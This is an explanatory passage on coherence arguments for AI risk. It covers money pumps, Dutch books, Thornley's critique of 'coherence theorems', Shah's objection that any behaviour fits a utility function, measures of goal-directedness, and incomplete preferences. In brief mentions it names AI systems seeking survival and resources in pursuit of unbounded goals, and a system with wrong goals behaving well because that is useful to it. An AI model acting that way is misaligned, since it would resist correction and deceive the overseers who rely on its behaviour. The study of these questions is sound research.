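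One objection is that a clever AI would foresee the loss. If it knows that the trader will make exactly these three offers, it can reason backwards from the last one. Holding a carrot, it would pay for the apple, so accepting the second trade would leave it with an apple and $0.97. It likes that less than the banana and $0.99 it would have after the first trade, so it will refuse the second. It then ends up with a banana for one cent, a price it was willing to pay, so it has lost nothing by its own standards.

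Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats this pump and gives another that works against agents who look ahead. The AI again starts with an apple, and the trader announces all the offers in advance:

1. Pay one cent to keep the apple and end the dealings.
2. If the AI refuses, it can swap the apple for a carrot, free of charge, and end the dealings.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the apple for a banana, free of charge.

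The AI would accept the third offer because it prefers a banana to an apple. So the second offer is a choice between a carrot and a banana, and it would take the carrot. The first offer is then a choice between a carrot and paying one cent for an apple, and it pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers. If adding a little money to every option doesn't change its preferences, a longer version of this pump can take more than a million dollars from it.

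The AI might avoid the pump by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that. Gustafsson replies that when the third offer arrives, the AI still prefers the banana, and it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If making the plan changes its preferences so that it no longer wants the banana, then it escapes only by giving up the cycle, as the argument concludes it should. This is a good reply about what is rational, but Bales's premise is a prediction about what AI will do. An AI trained never to pay for something it already has would escape this pump with its cycle intact, whether or not that is rational.

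### Independence and continuity

A similar pump works against some violations of independence. Suppose an AI prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences resemble many people's choices in the Allais paradox. The AI holds a ticket with a 34% chance of reaching a second stage, where it has a 33-in-34 chance of paying $2,500, so the overall chance of winning $2,500 is 33%.

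A trader offers to go away for a dollar. If the AI refuses and its ticket reaches the second stage, the trader will offer $2,400 for it, and the AI knows it would accept. Refusing to pay now therefore gives the AI a 34% chance of $2,400. It prefers its present ticket to that chance, even after paying a dollar to keep the ticket, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the same ticket and been a dollar richer however the draws came out.

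An AI that runs a chemical plant might violate continuity by refusing to accept even a tiny risk of a fatal explosion for a small gain, just as some people say they would refuse any such risk of death. It would pay one cent to remove a 10% risk of an explosion, and the same to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or one in a trillion, even as the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

If the cent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an explosion, the AI almost certainly wastes it by paying. But this isn't a money pump, because the loss isn't certain: if the cent does prevent an explosion, the AI is far better off for having paid. Gustafsson calls the argument "almost a money-pump argument" and still finds it compelling, because an exploiter can collect a fixed payment in return for practically nothing.

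Bales doubts that an AGI would have to avoid this. A system that tries to reduce suffering might assign infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and would then accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it, however small. Such a system would not be easy to cheat. If a stranger asked it for £100 in return for a tiny chance of an infinite benefit, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether another use of the £100 offered a better chance, as one usually would.

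So the first premise fails as stated, since it requires an exploitability argument for every axiom. Bales considers two ways to do without one for continuity. Theorists can drop the axiom and use existing formal models of agents without it, although these may constrain behaviour too little to be useful. They can also keep it as a simplifying assumption, which seems harmless for a first-pass model. If the plant's AI valued avoiding an explosion at $10 billion, which is a trillion cents, it would satisfy continuity and still pay a cent to remove any risk greater than one in a trillion, so an observer at the plant could not distinguish it from the AI that violates continuity.

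The completeness axiom is harder to justify by appeal to exploitation, because an AI may be able to avoid money pumps while its preferences remain incomplete.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

Writers on AI often call an agent coherent if its preferences fit expected-utility theory, and say that "coherence theorems" prove that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the usual candidates and concludes that no such theorem exists.

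Dominated strategies and losses do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Other theorems on the list do concern sure losses, but they are about beliefs. Suppose an AI assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 and gets $1 back whatever the weather. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. By de Finetti's theorem, an agent's stated probabilities avoid every Dutch book exactly when they fit the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* proposes this theorem as a test for language models. But an AI with consistent probabilities could still trade its apple in a circle.

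Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to making the argument work, but it starts from numbers that can be assigned only if preferences are already complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Thornley argues that the money pumps rest on debatable premises. For example, they assume that an agent won't let options it has already turned down affect its later choices. The fruit pumps also rule out only cycles of strict preference, while the theorem needs full transitivity, which covers ties as well. Gustafsson's argument for the full axiom assumes completeness.

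Several AI safety researchers replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They use the term for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some respect. Arbital presents its statement as only broadly the sort of thing such theorems say, and leaves the caveats to the proofs. Levine, writing in 2026, still uses the term loosely, calling von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a "classical coherence theorem". One critic offered Thornley a small coherence theorem: if an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that an agent without cyclic preferences need not be an expected-utility maximiser.

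By the end of that exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the mathematics. Thornley seems right on the point that matters for prediction, which is that "this AI won't throw money away" doesn't imply "this AI maximises expected utility" without further assumptions, the largest of which is completeness. But an AI with cyclic preferences, or preferences like those in the Allais paradox, is still open to losses that a more consistent AI would avoid. This is a reason to expect fewer of these particular violations, though it falls well short of showing that AI systems will satisfy all the axioms.

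John Wentworth and David Lorell prove another small result, without any trades, in *a simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other at each step, and only its room at midnight matters. Suppose also that it always stays where it is. When it starts in the first room, it could move to the second but doesn't, so if it is choosing well, the first room must be at least as good as the second. When it starts in the second, the same reasoning shows that the second must be at least as good as the first. This applies to every pair of rooms, so either all three are equally good, or the robot is sometimes in a worse room at midnight than it could have reached.

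The theorem doesn't cover uncertainty, and it assumes that only the final state has value. A robot that dislikes moving could stay put and be consistent. Wentworth and Lorell think this restriction shows that coherence matters when an agent acts now for the sake of something much later. If they are right, the argument should apply better to an AI planning a ten-year building project than to one that cares about each reply as it writes it.

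### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make AGI competent. Engineers improve each system, companies keep the ones that perform well and abandon the rest, and AI systems increasingly help to train their successors. If a system is less competent when it makes trades that bring it back to where it started with less money, this work should tend to remove that behavior.

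Bales accepts that the effort will reduce exploitability but not that it will eliminate it. Company boards face strong competitive pressure too, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three cities for a new office:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Oslo | Leeds | Madrid |
| Bob | Leeds | Madrid | Oslo |
| Carol | Madrid | Oslo | Leeds |

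On a board of three directors, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose Leeds over Madrid, Bob and Carol choose Madrid over Oslo, and Alice and Carol choose Oslo over Leeds. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's form a cycle, so in principle someone could drain its money through a series of trades. Democracies have a similar problem when successive governments reverse one another's policies. Bales infers that cycles must do these institutions little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

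Majority voting can lead a company's board to prefer one office location to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, but it doesn't follow that many boards have such cycles. If most rival companies also decide by majority vote, doing so won't put any one of them at a competitive disadvantage. And a board with a cycle would be unlikely to move its office three times, because somebody would object to reopening the question. An AI might likewise have cyclic preferences but avoid going around the cycle by following rules about when to reconsider a decision. Its developers would then have little reason to remove the cycle.

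Bales also mentions, without putting much weight on it, that greater intelligence might make an agent less consistent. Humans break the axioms in various ways, while many other animals nearly satisfy them. This may be because humans distinguish more options and so have more ways to be inconsistent. With ten options, there are 120 groups of three in which preferences could form a cycle, and with a thousand there are about 166 million.

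A more serious problem for the premise is that an agent loses nothing from trades that no one offers it. To exploit the AI with the fruit, a trader has to know about its cycle, want to use it, and have an apple, a banana and a carrot. If the cycle concerned three rare minerals, hardly anyone could do it. An agent can also lose money by going in circles with no trader involved, as the taxi passenger does, but Bales notes that this gives an AI reason to fix only the inconsistencies that ordinary events are likely to expose.

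Obeying the axioms also gives an agent little protection against the ways people usually take advantage of one another. Fraudsters lie, violent people make threats, employers exploit workers who have no better option, and investors profit from those who know less about the market. All of these tactics work on a perfect expected-utility maximiser. If a fraudster convinces it that a worthless company is about to double in value, its consistent preferences will lead it to buy the shares.

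Effort that developers put into removing cycles therefore can't go into teaching the AI to spot fraud or understand the stock market. Consistency also takes computation. Bales adds a stranger drawback, which arises if an AI trains its own successor. An AI with the fruit cycle prefers a banana to an apple, but to build a successor with no cycle, it has to leave out one of its three preferences. Suppose it leaves out this one and builds a successor that prefers apples to bananas. That successor will give up resources to turn bananas into apples, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. The original has therefore put effort into building something that will work against its own preferences.

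Bales concludes that the downsides of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits, so we should not expect it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees, and argues that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of an agent's limited computing power.

However, as Bales acknowledges, an adversary who got hold of an AI's source code might find the AI easier to exploit than a person. Even without the code, someone with access to a model can ask it about thousands of pairs of options and look for a cycle in its preferences, whereas a person would lose patience long before that. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues observed in 2025 that inconsistent probabilities and preferences leave language models directly open to Dutch books and money pumps, although preference cycles were rare in the models that *The Innate Economic Preferences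 of Language Models* (2026) tested. If AI agents come to control large sums of money, people will have a reason to search for the remaining cycles, and so developers will want to find them first.

### A pressure of unknown strength

A weaker claim survives most of these objections. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that inconsistency creates incentives for change: the agent may want to reform itself, its makers may select or design for consistency, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

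Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It first agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening visits, when $5 would have bought visits at any time. Some utility function fits even these choices, but if the assistant was just trying to get its user a good membership cheaply, it has wasted $52 a year. The assistant might notice, or the user might, and could complain to the company or switch to a better assistant.

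Grace also expects such reforms to leave an agent with roughly the same goals, which it then pursues with less waste. For example, an agent that sometimes gives ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for some elaborate sequence of red and blue. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives, each of whom spends time undoing the others' work. If she is right, pressure toward consistency also pushes agents to be goal-directed, meaning that they reliably bring about certain outcomes even when circumstances change.

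It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists roughly what it would take for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the realistic losses must be large enough to make this a priority, and the agent must treat the loss as a reason to change. The AI with the fruit cycle might not meet the last condition, because it liked every trade it made and could conclude that losing three cents per cycle is fine. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

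Humans are some evidence that selection removes violations of expected utility slowly, if at all, since people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace warns against reading too much into this, because well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans just as long. Developers can also change an AI far more easily than evolution can change a brain. *Revealed Rationality* proposes training language models directly for consistency, with a penalty that falls to zero when some set of probabilities or some utility function fits all of a model's answers.

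Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more consistent even when it doesn't target consistency. *Revealed Rationality* describes work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to forecast events and rewarded it according to what happened. The model's forecasts became harder to exploit with combinations of bets. This is an example of Grace's second route, but it may be an unusually favourable case. If a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, so training on outcomes penalises the inconsistency directly. Training wouldn't penalise a model for cyclic preferences over fruit unless some task made it trade fruit.

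That difference fits Bales's final, weaker version of the premise, which says that development makes an AGI more like an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Since developers do most of this work in training, the AGI should also be more like such an agent in situations that resemble training.

Suppose an AI that trades currencies for a bank sells a euro for $1.10, pays 160 yen for a euro, and sells a dollar for 140 yen. Anyone could trade $1.10 for a euro, the euro for yen, and the yen for dollars, making about four cents each time. Other traders would notice within minutes, and the bank would correct the AI or go out of business. The same AI might also be choosing among three designs for the bank's new headquarters, and prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the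 first. It will make that choice only once, so no one will ever discover the cycle. A utility function could therefore predict the AI's currency trades well but help little in predicting which design it picks.

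## The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function

The arguments from scarcity and exploitation are meant to show that a capable AI will act as if it maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that this conclusion is empty, because some utility function fits whatever an AI does. He is responding to a common argument for AI risk, according to which a superintelligent AI would look coherent to us and must therefore be an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous.

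### A robot that only twitches

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it is on wheels, and at each of three steps it can jerk a metre to the left, jerk a metre to the right or stay still. A random number generator makes the choice, and the robot goes left, right, left. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible histories, and this utility function fits what happened:

| History | Utility |
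|---|---|
| Left, right, left | 1 |
| Each of the other 26 | 0 |

The robot got the highest utility available, so it is a perfect as-if maximiser of this function. If it had gone right, right, left, we would have assigned utility 1 to that history instead. Nobody could have known which function to write down before the robot moved, so nobody could have used it to predict the robot's moves.

Shah's own version also covers a robot that reacts to what it sees. Given the robot's policy, let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Over three steps, the robot scores 3, and anything else scores at most 2. (The function needs a small repair if actions affect how long the robot runs. If staying still at the second step kept it going for ten extra steps, it could lose one point and gain ten. Awarding nothing after the first departure from the policy fixes this.)

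Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out fitting a utility function to any behaviour. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and when an observer knows exactly what each action leads to, the axioms require little more than preferences that don't form a cycle. The theorem is most useful when a few outcomes appear in many lotteries. For the traveller who ranks Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility of 0.75 alone determines every choice between lotteries over the three cities. But if each outcome is an entire history, each history needs its own utility, and a history that has happened once will not happen again.

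No one can run a money pump on the robot either, because it doesn't accept trades. Shah says such a robot could even be intelligent, since it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its wheels. He agrees that nobody would build one, but he is arguing that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals, whatever people choose to build.

The same point weakens a common worry, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If a function over histories wrongly assigns a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the error leads only to a stubbed toe. The worry makes more sense for a function that gets a broad concept wrong, such as what makes a human life go well, but an AI with such a function already has a goal. Shah expects most explicit maximisers to be goal-directed because a function stored inside a machine has to be fairly simple.

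### Adjusting beliefs as well

Bales makes the same objection and adds that an observer can adjust the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Even the AI that paid three cents to get its apple back can be described as maximising utility if its tastes depend on the time. Suppose it values a cent at 1, and values having a banana after the first offer, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third at 2 each, and any other item at 0. Accepting all three offers then brings it 6 at a cost of 3, a net gain of 3. Refusing them all would have brought it only 2, from the apple at the end.

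Restricting what the AI values isn't enough either. Suppose we insist that an AI cares only about its average winnings, and it leaves £1,000 in an account that pays nothing when another bank offers £50 in interest. We can still call it a maximiser if we assume it thinks the other bank has more than a 1-in-21 chance of collapsing and losing everything. Bales therefore wants to restrict both utilities and probabilities, for example by arguing that an AGI's probabilities will roughly track the evidence. But the original argument was supposed to yield predictions from very few assumptions, and now we need to know something about the AI first.

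### Utility and health points

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a different complaint in a discussion of Grace's essay on the pressure toward coherence. He thinks utility functions are as poor an abstraction for reasoning about AGI as health points are for reasoning about livers. In many video games, each character has a number of health points and dies when they run out.

Another commenter replied that real health points would be a great discovery. If every patient had a number, a bullet in the thigh always removed five points, and people nearly always died at zero, doctors could use the number to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to how economists use utility. But he thought that doctors who set out to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would overlook cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. He argued that to understand goals,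 we similarly need to talk about concepts, instincts and desires, and the roles they play in thinking.

Ngo's objection is stronger against designing an AI around a utility function than against using one to predict an AI's behaviour. An economist can predict how many pastries a shopper will buy without a theory of appetite. But the objection also matters for prediction when circumstances change a lot. If the rule about bullets was based on healthy adults, a doctor who knew nothing about blood loss couldn't tell whether it would hold for infants.

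### What resources add

John Wentworth thought Shah's claim that all behaviour maximises utility was badly misleading. He argued that a coherence theorem applies only once someone has specified the outcomes and resources, and that the result is trivial only if they choose trivial ones, such as entire histories. He proposed inferring an agent's preferences from what it spends resources to get, which is also how the exchange rates in the hospital example were derived.

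Suppose each jerk uses one unit of the robot's battery and staying still uses none. By going left, right, left, the robot used three units and ended up a metre to the left. It could have reached the same place with one unit by going left once and then staying still. No utility function fits this behaviour if it must depend only on the robot's final position and remaining charge, and must increase with charge. Under these requirements, the claim that the robot maximises utility is false, though without them it would be true whatever the robot did.

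Shah accepted most of this. He agreed that the theorems are informative if the agent values some resources only as a means to other things, and that these resources are often easy to identify for a particular system. But he objected that people had used this assumption in an abstract argument without stating it, which left listeners (at one time including him) thinking that AI risk followed from simple axioms. He was about 98% confident that no specific coherence theorem would change his objection.

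Wentworth called this a fair answer and said that he and Shah basically agreed. He still thought Shah's essay had left many readers believing that coherence arguments are harder to apply to real systems than they are. Wentworth and Shah both seem right. The assumption about resources is often reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to defend it for the particular system in question, which is easy for a trading program and much harder for an AI that refuses on principle to use some of its computing power.

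### Choices nobody has seen yet

Another reply is to test the function on what the system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a robot moves left, right, left, which fits the guess that it wants to finish a metre to the left of where it started. On the next run, after two steps, an experimenter pushes the robot to a point two metres left of the start. If the guess is correct, the robot will now move right, whereas a robot driven by a random number generator is just as likely to move further left.

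Shah agreed that the claim has content when we know this kind of thing about a system, but he asked how anyone could know it about an AI described only as intelligent. His function can fit a complete policy, including the robot's response to every possible push, if we write the function after learning the responses. A new test is therefore informative only if the observer specifies the function and the agent's beliefs before seeing the result.

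### Simple goals and simple rules

A utility function can also be too complicated to be worth using. Brangus (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a utility maximiser. If a robot only twitches, a short program could predict its behaviour by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world and then chose the action whose consequences matched those of the actual twitches would be much longer and no more accurate.

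With a chess program, by contrast, someone could in principle predict the next move by working through the code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask which move would help the program win. Brangus counts this as a separate sense in which a goal can be the more efficient description, because it saves time even if the predictions are a little worse.

That sense depends on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people without technical knowledge, including some of his relatives, can best predict a laptop by treating it as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry about it taking over the world. Using program length avoids some of this dependence, because changing the programming language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. But finding the shortest program requires knowing how the system behaves, and anyone who knew that about a proposed AGI could check directly for any behaviour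 that worried them.

Simplicity also rules out many systems that are possible only on paper. A policy that responds at random to every possible history needs an entry for each one. With ten possible observations at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 histories, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any AI that people can build must have a shorter description.

That description may still be a rule about actions. "Never tell a lie" is a short rule, but it becomes very complicated when written as a utility function over states of the world. So a supporter has to claim that simple goals, together with simple beliefs, will predict a capable AI's behaviour better than simple rules do. Bales suggests expecting simple utility functions because they take less computing power to use and because successful agents may generally favour simplicity. Neither reason shows that goals will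 predict behaviour better than rules, and people follow both.

### Preferences about the future

Yudkowsky thinks the objection misunderstands the original argument. An AI could in theory have a limitless preference for histories in which it trades fruit in circles, but most training grades an AI on later results. Such training will remove circular habits that waste effort, as evolution did in animals.

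Another researcher replied that this argument combines two claims. The first is that the AI cares about what eventually happens, and the second is that an AI that competently pursues such outcomes will be consistent and seek useful resources. Training can support the first claim, but coherence theorems cannot. The researcher imagined teenagers playing a stock-market game who only want to make share prices show funny numbers and don't care about finishing with lots of pretend money. Their market would be full of opportunities for free profit.

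A defender of coherence arguments replied that the pranksters would soon run out of money, leaving the players who traded sensibly to set the prices. That would happen in a market where players need money to keep trading, but if the teacher gave everyone a new balance each morning, the pranks could go on all term. Similarly, the pressure toward consistency that Grace describes depends on whether waste has consequences for the AI or its makers.

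It isn't obvious what a preference about the future should include. If utility depends only on the final state of the world, it leaves out much of what people care about. Someone who promised to repay a friend from their own earnings cares where the money comes from, as well as whether the friend gets it. If utility can depend on every detail of how things happened, the twitching robot once again counts as a maximiser. A useful version lies between the two and names in advance a few features of the future, or of how it comes about, that the agent is supposed to care about.

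### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns some of these ideas into a measurement by comparing two ways of predicting how an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. One treats the object as a "device", whose next move depends on its last move and what is in the square in front of it. The other treats it as an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of error. The method starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to favour whichever predicts the moves better.

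| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Both descriptions predicted the random moves badly, so the last result is only weak evidence for the device description. The third result is more interesting because the object still counted as an agent even though it took nearly twice as long as it needed. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.

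The results also depend on which goals the observer considers. One path led towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did worse than the device description when Orseau and colleagues assumed a single fixed goal, but it did much better once they allowed the goal to change occasionally.

Counting as an agent in this sense doesn't require planning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

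### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure is how much better we can predict the mouse's behaviour by assuming that it wants cheese.

The utility-based model assumes that the mouse prefers cheese with some strength and is otherwise as random as possible. The best strength makes it go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The rival model tosses a fair coin. The measure is the difference between the average logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give to what the mouse does:

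(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

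To avoid Shah's problem, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer leave the system's own actions out of the utility function. If the function could refer directly to the mouse's movements, any mouse that moved in a fixed way would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. An observer would learn more from the text's effects.

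In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal region on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. As they made the region larger, the agent's score for that goal fell, since more ways of moving would have reached it. But when the method could search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the region, so its behaviour was consistent with the goal of reaching only those squares. The wide and narrow goals predict the same behaviour until something blocks the nearest squares.

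In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such problems are general. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to win in under an hour. They also point out that two mice competing for the same cheese have to predict each other, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable. They conclude that these measures show only how well a model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure.

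With a first-pass model, we mainly want to know how well it fits the behaviour. But which goal fits still matters, because a player who wants to win in under an hour will take risks that a more patient player wouldn't. Behaviour in familiar conditions may not show which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which extends such tests to language models, warns that a system with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

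### A claim that could be wrong

Saying that an AGI-level system managing a company's deliveries "maximises utility" rules out no behaviour. A more informative claim might be that it acts as if it trades off late parcels, fuel and drivers' hours at fairly steady rates, and that its beliefs about traffic are roughly accurate. An observer could test this by estimating the rates from the system's choices in January and recording them before February. If the claim is right, those rates should predict its February routes, including on a day when a bridge closes, better than assuming that it will repeat its usual routes or follow a few simple dispatch rules.

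This could turn out to be false. The system might keep sending vans to the closed bridge, or the observer might have to add a new exception for each week's choices. A general claim about AGI-level systems would be that short functions like this one, fixed in advance, will usually do better in such comparisons over some stated range of situations.

Even a true claim of this kind might not show that an AI is dangerous. Bales gives the example of a utility function that assigns 1 to every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An AI with that goal has a reason to survive and gather resources indefinitely, whereas one whose only goal is to win today's game has much less reason to. Both are utility maximisers, so the argument for danger depends mostly on which goals AI systems will have.

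Bales also wonders whether, once we know enough about an AI's goals to restrict its utility function, we will learn more from that knowledge than from the expected-utility model. We often will. For example, anyone who knows that the delivery system cares about punctuality can guess that it will send vans around the closed bridge. But if the price of fuel doubles, they will need to know how much weight it gives punctuality relative to fuel costs to predict how many late parcels it will accept to save a tank of diesel.

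## Agents with incomplete preferences or several competing goals

An AI might be very hard to exploit and still have no single utility function, because for some pairs of options it may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. Such incomplete preferences violate the completeness axiom, which is the hardest axiom to defend with the exploitation argument.

### Options that an agent doesn't rank

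Suppose a town lets an AI spend a small grant. The AI can have an old painting restored (A), have the painting restored and its frame cleaned (A+), or build a playground (B). It prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and A or between B and A+.

One might say that the AI finds the playground and the painting equally good, and give them the same utility. But the same reasoning applies to the playground and A+, so

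u(B) = u(A) and u(B) = u(A+), which means u(A) = u(A+)

and that contradicts the AI's preference for A+ over A. Changing B's number slightly doesn't help, because B would then rank above or below at least one of the others.

If an AI is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to one will make it prefer that one. For example, an AI indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But if it has a preference gap between the painting and the playground, adding a clean frame to the painting won't make it prefer the painting. One way to find gaps is therefore to improve an option slightly and see whether the agent's choice changes.

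In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) notes that someone may always take mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Bales, Cohen and Handfield say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences like these are everywhere in ordinary life, but standard decision theory has no advice for people who have them.

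*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that vague beliefs can also create gaps in an agent's preferences. An AI that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 40% and 60% might pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and sell such a ticket for 65 cents, but neither buy nor sell at 50 cents.

### A money pump and a rule that blocks it

Incomplete preferences can still leave an agent worse off. Suppose the town's AI has arranged A+. A contractor offers to build the playground instead, and the AI accepts, as its preferences allow. The contractor then offers to replace the playground with A, and the AI accepts again. It could have kept A+ and now has A, which it likes less.

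Unlike the AI that traded fruit in a circle, this one could have refused either offer, because refusing would have fitted its preferences just as well. It can therefore protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, it refuses A, which is worse than A+, and keeps the playground.

The rule never makes the AI act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it looks ahead. The AI would have no acceptable choice only if every remaining option were worse than something it had given up, and it would have foreseen this before giving that thing up. Gustafsson would call the rule irrational, but Thornley replies that an AI's designer only needs the AI to be able to make a plan and stick to it. Such an AI therefore need not be exploitable, but this doesn't show that ordinary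 training will produce one.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a set of theorems about a rule of this kind. Under this rule, an agent chooses any plan that is acceptable now, except those that another currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it had a choice. Petersen proves that an agent that applies the rule while reasoning backwards from its last choice is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, as long as its preferences contain no cycles.

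Over time, the rule could make the AI act as if it had filled in the gaps in its preferences. After giving up A+ for the playground, the AI refuses to swap the playground for A, just as if it preferred the playground. Petersen argues that this changes nothing important when the agent knows what choices are coming. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water.

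Options the agent didn't know about can fill some gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as painting projects and playground projects, and the agent ranks all the options within each group but none across groups. Then it never comes to rank the best painting project against the best playground project, however many choices it faces.

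In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent which settles on a plan at the start will then behave as though its preferences were complete, and that its behaviour is what matters. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so treating its first choice as a preference could lead to wrong predictions. A utility function could predict the rest of the mule's walk once it has set out, but not the walk it will take tomorrow.

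### A committee with vetoes

Incomplete preferences also arise when several goals jointly determine what one system does. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) considers a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto any change. Wentworth argues that, with finitely many options, such a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in circles, including incomplete ones. When the committee has a gap between two options, it keeps the one it has, whereas Thornley's agent chooses at random.

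Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about how stable such committees are. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members can gain by making a deal. Its example is a committee of two, John and David, who must share a pizza.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each of the others. Suppose a restaurant brings them mushroom on half of all evenings and anchovy on the other half. It will swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy, or an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, but makes only one swap an evening. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat whatever comes. They could do better:

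| Plan | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |
| Swap only the anchovy | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Swap only the mushroom | 1 | 3 |

If John agrees in advance to give up his veto on mushroom nights, and David gives up his on anchovy nights, they move from the first plan to the second and both gain. They eat anchovy as often as before, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. The committee also behaves like a single maximiser that gives pepperoni a utility of 3, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1.

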